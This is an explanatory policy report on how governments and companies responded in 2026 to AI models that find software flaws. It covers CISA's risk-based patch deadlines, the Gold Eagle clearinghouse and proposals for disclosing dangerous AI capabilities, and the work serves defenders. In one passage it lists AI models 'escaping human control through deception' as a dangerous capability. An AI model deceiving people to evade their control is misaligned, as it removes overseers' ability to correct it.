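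Whitehouse advised dealing first with Internet-facing systems, switching on automatic updates where possible and expecting to patch more often, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He also warned that some old systems might not be worth keeping if nobody could secure them. This advice is practical for an operator who has staff. Whitehouse did not predict when the wave would come, how many updates it would bring or which products it would affect, and he probably couldn't have. His post also included no funding to replace the old systems.

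Seven weeks later, on 22 June, the heads of six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued a joint statement. These countries share intelligence in an alliance known as the Five Eyes. In Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), they wrote to boards and executives, and warned that AI would soon transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They asked leaders to do five things:

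1. Disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable from outside.
2. Patch faster.
3. Deal with systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Limit who can access critical systems, and check identities strictly.
5. Rehearse the response to a break-in.

The agencies admitted that none of this was new. They set no deadlines for the five measures, did not define "faster", provided no funding, and imposed no duties. Their forecast proved right, since an open-weight model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 arrived in November. But a board that read the statement in June could not tell whether it had already done enough.

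Writing to boards still made sense, because boards control budgets. The agencies asked them to give their security managers "authority and resources", which a government cannot give to managers in a private company. A security manager who had asked for more staff could now show the board a request signed by six agency heads. The statement is much less useful to an organisation whose board already agrees but has no money.

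### Three days, fourteen days or the next upgrade

On 10 June 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered the government's civilian agencies to patch within set time limits (*BOD 26-04*). The directive does not apply to military systems or private companies.

CISA has kept a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using since 2021, and the old rule applied the same clock to all of them. Under the new directive, the time limit for a flaw depends on four questions:

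- Can people outside the agency reach the vulnerable machine?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give full control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every catalogued flaw, so an agency only has to work out which of its machines are exposed. *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (Netzer, 2026) reproduces the patch deadlines for all sixteen combinations of answers.

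| Machine and flaw | Automated, full control | Automated, partial control | Not automated, full control | Not automated, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, attackers using the flaw | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check | 14 days |
| Exposed, no known use | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, attackers using the flaw | 3 days + check | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
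| Not exposed, no known use | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

The "check" is a forensic triage, a quick search for signs that an attacker is already inside. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance divides the triage into stages, timed from when CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue. An agency has two hours to decide whether it is affected. By the end of the first day, it should have saved the contents of the machine's memory and then installed the patch, in that order because a restart erases the memory and any evidence in it. The analysis follows on the second day, and a report is due by the end of the third.

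Suppose the invented hospital belongs to a federal agency, and its mail server and printers contain the flawed file-unpacking code. Anyone can send the mail server a booby-trapped file, the sending can be automated, and a careful attacker can gain full control. No attacker is known to have used the flaw, so the hospital has three days to install a patch once it is released. The mail-server company released its patch on day 45, so the hospital has to install it by day 48 rather than wait for its monthly maintenance on day 60.

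The printers are inside the building, where outsiders can't reach them, so the hospital has 60 days to install their patch after its release on day 70. If attackers begin to use the flaw on day 90 and CISA adds it to the catalogue, the limit drops to three days and the hospital also has to check the printers for intruders. An agency that can't patch an exposed machine in time can get a longer limit by taking it off the public Internet. Doing this with the mail server would extend its limit from three days to 60, but the hospital would stop receiving email.

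### Whether agencies can meet the limits

CISA argues that agencies can patch the worst flaws faster if they stop hurrying over the rest. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reported that at one large agency, CISA found only 1% of vulnerabilities in the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the section of CISA responsible for the catalogue, still expects three-day limits to come up often. They could both be right, because an agency with 20,000 open vulnerabilities in the same proportions would have 200 to fix within three days.

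Beardsley doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep up such a pace. Lawyers at Wiley Rein described the limits as "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). They noted that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch, or flaws that attackers use before CISA has catalogued them. The directive binds operators, not vendors, so it can't make the printer company finish any sooner.

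Agencies had about two months to update their policies and have until 7 December to start meeting the time limits. CISA was already setting short deadlines in August. In *CISA Warns Agencies to Patch Actively Exploited Oracle WebLogic Proxy Flaw*, Waqas (2026) reported a 27 August deadline for a flaw in Oracle software. ComplianceHub (2026) described six flaws that CISA added to the catalogue on 26 August, with two to be fixed by 29 August and four by 9 September. Five of the six were between four and eleven years old, so the operators caught by attackers had ignored the patches for years.

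The sixth flaw was in NetScaler, Citrix equipment that many companies put between the Internet and their own networks. It shows a weakness in ranking flaws by expected harm. Citrix released the patch on 30 June and said the flaw could make the equipment unstable. On 14 August the research firm watchTowr showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run programs on the equipment without a password, and attacks began soon afterwards.

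An agency that applied CISA's table in June and trusted Citrix's description would have classified the flaw as exposed, with no known exploitation and only partial control for an attacker. If the agency thought attackers couldn't automate the attack, it would have had 60 days to patch, until 29 August, about two weeks after the exploit became public. If it assumed they could, it would have had 14 days, until mid-July.

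The government's programme for certifying cloud services, FedRAMP (2026), told providers to treat every attack as automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't. It also brought its new patching rules forward from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. Providers that don't comply by 7 March 2027 lose their certification and with it their federal customers. Agencies face less definite consequences. SecurityWeek noted that the 2021 directive required them to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines.

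The deadlines may also affect companies that CISA has no authority over. ComplianceHub, which writes for corporate compliance staff, reported that insurers ask applicants how quickly they fix flaws listed in CISA's catalogue, and that large customers set terms for this in supply contracts. Wiley Rein's lawyers warned that courts or customers might mistake three days for the standard everyone should meet.

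### Executive Order 14409 and its clearinghouse

President Trump had signed the order behind CISA's directive eight days earlier, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, working with CISA and other agencies, 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The clearinghouse was to stop teams from scanning the same software, confirm and prioritize the flaws they found, and help distribute the patches. Companies could take part if they wished.

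The order also told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to powerful AI models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are therefore counted back from the release to partners in a programme like Glasswing, not from public release. The government would help choose the partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

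Early access for the government could shorten everyone else's head start. Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models lasted roughly seven months. With a lead of that length, partners that wait 30 days while the government tests a model would have about six months left to repair their software. The wait is worthwhile if the government uses the time to choose better partners or to secure systems that no partner would have covered, but a developer that expects a rival within weeks has good reason to skip it.

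The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several weaknesses. The scheme fails if a major developer does not take part. The order left agencies to decide which models it covers. The order also relied on existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for money to run the clearinghouse in 2027. A central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers.

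The clearinghouse opened on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank reports of flaws. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it relies on VINCE, a platform run with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE. Gold Eagle concentrates on open-source software.

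SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the initiative could coordinate repairs but not order them. The administration had not said who would run it day to day, how it would protect the data, or which companies were participating, although Anthropic had said it would join.

By September the division of labour was a little clearer. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), another Wiley Rein alert, explains that Gold Eagle checks AI-generated reports, removes duplicates and passes on the results through VINCE, while people who find ordinary flaws keep using VINCE. That could spare maintainers some duplicate reports and inflated severity ratings. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were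 overblown but saw some use in a service that tells organisations what to patch first.

The government has not announced how many flaws Gold Eagle has received or how many patches it has helped distribute. Anthropic's public dashboard, despite its faults, lets outsiders see that repairs are falling behind reports. Without similar figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Gold Eagle has reduced the backlog or only added another step to the process.

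Industry had also set up two clearinghouses. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and the security company Chainguard runs Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. To avoid scanning the same program twice, teams need to see one another's plans, which works best with a single shared list. With three lists, one of which doesn't name its members, a team can't be sure that nobody else is already searching the code it picked.

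The fear of lawsuits also returned. Companies that share information about threats rely on a 2015 law to protect them from liability. The 1998 Act gave similar protection to companies that shared what they knew about the year 2000 problem, and it ran well past the deadline it was written for. But in February Congress had renewed the 2015 law only until 30 September, so a company deciding in August whether to join Gold Eagle couldn't know whether the protection would last beyond the next month.

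### What organisations did

The largest reported response came from Bank of America, whose chief was among those summoned in April. The bank hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found and spent more than $100 million, according to *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The meeting may have made it easier to approve the money. But the contractors were working through specific flaws in the bank's own systems, so the information they acted on was closer to the Heartbleed emails, which listed vulnerable machines, than to a general warning.

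Wong reported in November that FIS, whose software runs many banks' accounts and payments, had moved to monthly security patches and was more than doubling its cybersecurity investment (*FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws*, 2026). This matters more to small banks than anything Bessent told the large ones, because small banks can't repair the software they buy from FIS.

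More frequent patches also mean more work for clients. If a bank takes 43 days to install each patch and a new one arrives every 30 days, the bank is always at least one patch behind, and two behind for 13 of every 30 days. It gets the full benefit of more frequent patches only if it also installs them faster.

In the same week as the NCSC's post, NHS England told its teams to make nearly all their public source code private by 11 May, because of AI tools "capable of large-scale code ingestion". *The NCSC says brace for a patch wave*, by the small British consultancy Steelwise, criticises the order and cites Terence Eden, who once led the British government's work on open source. He noted that the NHS had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app without incident, and government guidance encourages publication. Steelwise adds that AI can find flaws in finished programs without the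 source code, and that managers who think hiding the code has dealt with the danger may spend less on patching.

The criticism is mostly right, though hiding code has some value. If a program runs only on NHS servers, attackers can't download a copy to take apart. They also can't watch for quiet fixes, which is how outsiders worked out the Dirty Frag flaw. But anyone may already have copied code that was public for years, and friendly researchers can no longer read the current version and report flaws. The order might give a team some weeks to fix its worst flaws, but it makes little sense as a permanent rule.

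### How fast organisations patched before the warnings

The best-known figures on patching come from the American telephone company Verizon, whose annual report on data breaches CISA cited when it announced the directive. In 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full repair rose to 43 days. That median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished repairing, and so understates how long flaws stay open.

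These figures cover the year before the warnings, so they can't show whether the warnings worked. They do show that organisations left about three quarters of the flaws in the catalogue at least partly unrepaired, even though every one was public and attackers were known to be using it. CISA officials wrote that "defenders are already struggling to keep up", and they were describing a time when AI had found far fewer flaws.

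A three-day limit is about one-fourteenth of the 43-day median. To meet it, an agency would need automatic updates, spare machines to test on and permission to interrupt services at short notice. The executive order told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, but it did not promise them staff.

### Whether a warning works without a deadline, money or staff

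No one has compared organisations that received the 2026 warnings with a group that didn't. Earlier cases, such as the NHS alerts before WannaCry, suggest that a general warning may do little on its own. The organisations known to have spent heavily in 2026 already had money, and at least one had a list of its own security flaws.

A general warning can still help organizations that haven't paid attention to the problem. The Five Eyes statement may be enough to persuade a rich company to fund faster patching if its board has never thought about it. But the same statement doesn't add staff at a rural hospital that has two technicians and already knows it should patch faster.

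CISA's directive will allow a rough test of whether deadlines speed up repairs. From 7 December it binds civilian agencies, while state governments are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, AFCEA reported. Anyone who scans both groups' Internet-facing machines could measure how their repair times change. The groups differ in size and budget, so comparing these changes is fairer than comparing the times themselves. If only the agencies speed up, the deadline is probably the cause. If both speed up equally, a shared cause such as better tools or the publicity is more likely.

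### Whether repeated alarms lose force

The bank meeting, the patch-wave post and the Five Eyes statement came within eleven weeks of one another, with no known disaster between one warning and the next. A board may reasonably trust each new warning less.

Suppose a board thinks the warnings are equally likely to be good or poor. Half of good warnings precede a serious attack on firms like its own, but only a tenth of poor ones do. Extra precautions cost 2 and prevent a loss of 10, so they are worth taking if the chance of an attack is above 20%. The table tracks the board through several warnings, none of which is followed by an attack.

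| Quiet warnings so far | Board's confidence that the warnings are good | Chance that the next warning precedes an attack | Worth acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | Yes |
| One | 36% | 24% | Yes |
| Two | 24% | 19% | No |

The board acts on the first two warnings and ignores the third, although it has made no mistake in its reasoning. In practice, the board should lose confidence in the warnings more slowly than this, because its precautions may have prevented attacks.

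The evidence that this has happened to security warnings is thin, but it includes the notification trial by Li and colleagues, in which reminders had no effect.

Repetition does less to weaken the catalogue of exploited flaws, because each entry reports attacks that have already happened. CISA also does not ask agencies to rush to fix every flaw. At the August Black Hat conference, its acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization". But if agencies regularly miss the three-day limit without consequences, their staff will learn to treat three days as a month, and they will bring that expectation to the next urgent notice.

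## Proposals for a standing warning system for AI capabilities

Governments and AI companies improvised most of the warnings of 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and the company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) called this a "pickup game" because the two sides had to invent the rules as they went. Researchers had proposed a permanent procedure two years earlier, and others have since suggested different ones.

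### Reporting what a model can do

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapted coordinated vulnerability disclosure to AI after interviewing 66 experts. Under their design, a finder reports a dangerous model capability even if nobody has yet identified a specific flaw it could attack.

O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of a reportable capability from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which refers to "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyber attacks, and escaping human control through deception. Many of the experts thought such definitions too vague. Companies might then report everything if they fear punishment for silence, or nothing if they doubt the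 law will protect them. O'Brien and colleagues wanted agreed thresholds, noting that one official might take a "high" danger to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000, but they did not set any.

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter memo by three members of the same team, added a trigger that is easier to measure. Congress would require reports on every model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and officials could change that threshold as training methods improved.

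Reports could come from the developer, testers it hires, independent researchers or government evaluators. They would go to a coordinator, preferably a federal office, with 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million a year. With an expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, the office would have about $8,000 to $80,000 to spend on each.

### One report, step by step

Suppose a company is halfway through training a model when its testers find that the model can take over the devices that dose chemicals at water plants. It succeeds in six attempts out of ten, and the company's previous model never succeeded. Under the 2024 design, the report would travel roughly as follows:

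1. The company describes all its tests for dangerous capabilities, the precautions it has taken and the computing power it used. It leaves out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a competitor might want to steal. The proposal calls for a deadline without setting one. With the 72 hours that a 2022 law allows for reporting cyber incidents, the report would arrive by day 3.
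2. The coordinator decides what kind of danger this is and how urgent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a scale like the one CISA uses for software flaws, which runs from "track" to "act".
3. The coordinator sends the report to the cyber working group, which CISA leads and which includes offices from the Energy and Treasury departments. One message goes to the whole group, so each office knows who else has the report.
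4. CISA repeats the test. Because tampering with drinking water could kill hundreds of people, it also alerts the President and the National Security Council.
5. The company tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. It then lets the agencies and the device makers use the model to look for flaws.
6. The device makers write patches, and the water utilities install them.

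If the patches are ready on day 90 and an open-weight model with the same ability appears after seven months, as happened with Mythos Preview, the utilities have about 120 days to install the patches. Since the median time to patch even a flaw that attackers are already exploiting is 87 days, many utilities could still be exposed when the open model arrives.

The 2024 proposal includes a cyber example in which a hostile country builds a similar model a year later but achieves almost nothing because defenders have already patched the major flaws. In 2026 defenders had less time and got less done, as the backlog of unpatched flaws reported by Anthropic shows. The proposal describes in detail how to get a report to the right officials but barely covers the last step, installing the fixes, and it would not require a water utility to install anything.

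### Three other designs

Four employees of the cable company Comcast wrote a proposal for "Responsible Advanced Access", which Aspen Digital published. They accept that some organisations should get a powerful model before others, but object to the developer choosing them privately, because no single company knows which products every industry depends on and firms with early access gain an advantage over their competitors. They call for published answers to five questions: who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order access widens, who coordinates, and who sets and enforces the rules.

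Comcast has an interest in this, since it would probably qualify and Anthropic did not name it as a launch partner. The argument is still sound, because a small printer company can't apply for access under criteria it has never seen. But the proposal mostly lists questions and leaves the difficult answers to a public debate. It acknowledges that early access costs money, because operators have to repair more flaws sooner and developers have to supervise more users.

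Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where company staff and intelligence analysts would exchange classified information. A developer can see that someone keeps asking its model about a pathogen but can't tell whether that person works for a weapons programme, while an intelligence agency may know about the programme but never see the questions. Companies would send the centre suspicious patterns and test results, but not identifiable user logs. They would help govern the centre, which could not use the information to punish them. Outsiders would receive redacted versions of its reports.

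The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can't permanently keep a given capability from terrorists, because the cost of reproducing it falls so quickly. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of soil. She calls the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use it for repairs and preparation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made a similar case for adapting to AI as well as restricting it.

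Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of open models, or researchers can forecast a capability before any model has it. The buffer after Mythos Preview was seven months, but defenders who started preparing when AISI published its trend in November 2025 would have had twelve.

| Design | Who decides | Who learns of the danger | Length of the head start | Duty that follows |
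|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien and colleagues | Federal coordinator and lead agencies | Working groups of agencies, companies and researchers | Until the news leaks or others catch up | Developers must report, if Congress agrees |
| Aspen Digital | Whoever applies the published rules | Organisations that meet the criteria | Set in stages, with no dates | Handle the model securely and share lessons |
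| Hersman | Joint board of government and companies | People with security clearances, others in part | Not fixed | Companies share signs of misuse |
| Toner | Each government and organisation | Everyone | From the first clear forecast until the capability is cheap | None, but a large programme of preparation |

The designs could work together, since a fusion centre could supply the coordinator and published rules could govern who gets a model during the buffer. Only Toner focuses mainly on the operators. Her examples include providing training to infrastructure companies, building new tools into software that people already use, and planning for recovery after a major attack. She says she is not a security expert and offers these as illustrations.

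### Objections to a central warning office

A central office that collects reports of dangerous capabilities would attract spies, though a capability report reveals much less than a store of unpatched flaws. Knowing that a model can attack water plants does not tell a thief how to do it. O'Brien and colleagues would also collect only what the coordinator needs, but their reports would include the location and provider of the computers used for training, which someone hoping to steal the model would want. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. In their plan, the biology group has 12 members, and five more offices join every group. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 16%.

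Developers may also report late, or not at all. In 2024 they feared leaks of trade secrets, and they have since seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. Suppose a report carries a 10% chance of a suspension that costs $50 million. Staying silent then saves the company $5 million on average. If regulators would discover one concealed finding in four, the fine for concealment has to exceed $20 million to make reporting the cheaper choice. Protecting those who report in good faith, as Hersman proposes, makes reporting less risky, and protecting whistleblowers makes concealment more likely to be discovered. O'Brien and colleagues want both protections, along with penalties for missing or inaccurate reports.

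A developer may have the opposite motive and heavily publicize a capability because it makes the product look impressive. Government testers could check the claim before anyone spends money on it, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. That is a good reason to fund them even if none of the other proposals go ahead.

None of this helps if a dangerous capability first appears in an open-weight model from a company that never reports. According to the 2024 paper, its process works only if attackers either don't know about a capability or can't access it, and neither holds after an open release. American law would not bind a Chinese developer, and a threshold based on computing power would miss a model that was trained with little of it but performed unexpectedly well. So far open models have trailed the best closed ones by months, so the leading models have given some warning. Toner also worries that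 a new technique could suddenly make models already downloaded much better at hacking. Any warning would then be public and give defenders no head start, so preparations that don't depend on knowing the particular attack would matter most.

Governments may also want to use what they learn, as the NSA did with the flaw behind EternalBlue. The US uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal a flaw or keep it secret, and Kraprayoon and colleagues list it as one mechanism a warning system could build on. But the incentive to use such knowledge has grown. Three days after the June 2026 order, a presidential memorandum told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

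Housing the coordinator in a civilian department would help, and Hersman would keep her centre out of foreign intelligence collection. Neither measure determines what an agency must do with a flaw it finds while testing a new model. A rule requiring the agency to report such flaws to the vendor within a fixed time would answer the objection better, but none of the four designs includes one.

### Warnings where no patch exists

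A software company can write one patch and copy it to millions of machines, but a vaccine against a new virus takes time to develop, and someone then has to manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

O'Brien and colleagues describe an example in which academic testers find that an AI tool for biological design has become much better at proposing viable viruses. They expect many others to be able to build a similar tool within six to twelve months. The health or defence department leads the response, and a secure laboratory checks the finding. Officials ask the developer to restrict access to the tool. DNA synthesis companies work with researchers on better ways to recognise dangerous orders, because their existing checks look for similarity to known pathogens. Other scientists use the same tool to design vaccines.

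Each step is harder than its cyber equivalent. CISA can test an exploit on a spare computer, but testing a pathogen design needs a high-security laboratory, and making some substances is a crime, even to prove that a model can design them. Better DNA screening is the closest thing to a patch, since a few companies can protect everyone. But a buyer refused by one company can try another, and a company that screens strictly bears the cost while the public gets the benefit. Warning all the companies at once won't remove the incentive to screen loosely, so they probably need a common rule as well as a common warning.

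Publicity is also more dangerous. A would-be attacker can learn which tool to get from a notice that names it and describes what it can do. A public warning about software can be worth that risk if enough operators act on it. But if ordinary people can do nothing to protect themselves, any increase in the risk of attack makes the warning harmful.

Officials can still speak openly about preparations that work against many diseases. Toner lists stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, vaccines against whole families of viruses, and factories that can quickly scale up production. Officials can request funding for these without revealing a method of attack. The details of a particular finding should go only to the people who can act on it.

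Sharing even that much can be legally risky. Export control laws restrict information that could help someone make a weapon, so a company that sends such a finding to the wrong person may face criminal charges. Hersman would still start her centre with biology, because there is fairly wide agreement that biological risks from AI are coming. She cites a 2025 test in which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The test measured knowledge, which is only part of what someone needs to make a weapon.

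### What governments and companies have tried

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report test results to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which O'Brien and colleagues thought was badly placed to pass them on to other agencies. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The clearinghouse that his administration opened in July 2026 handles software flaws, so it covers only the last stage of the process that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024.

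Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, welcomed Trump's June 2026 order but collected colleagues' criticisms of it. The order's tests cover hacking but not biology. The order doesn't say whether they apply to models a company keeps for internal use, which may be its most capable. It gives outside evaluators no role. Kraprayoon added that "access alone won't make defenders more secure", because hospitals also need tools that fit their work and people to set them up.

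Two developers have given selected partners early access, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI at the government's request. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The centre, a critic of the administration, regards the scheme as voluntary only in name. The twelve days between the limited release and the clearance are too few for most operators to install even one patch.

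Nobody has yet tried publishing rules for access. The administration finalised its framework for testing new models in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read it by September, while most open-source developers had not. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Small developers therefore can't tell whether the rules apply to them, and operators don't know who is getting early access.

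Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners and that independent research centres check the government's tests, since the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests adding a public threshold, such as one based on computing power, to the classified tests. Developers would know whether to expect a review, and attackers would learn nothing useful.

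The fusion centre and the biology working groups remain proposals. Hersman wants officials and companies to rehearse with simulated crises before they rely on any new body. Such an exercise could test the least developed part of the 2024 design by measuring how many days the report about the water plants takes to reach a small utility with no security staff.
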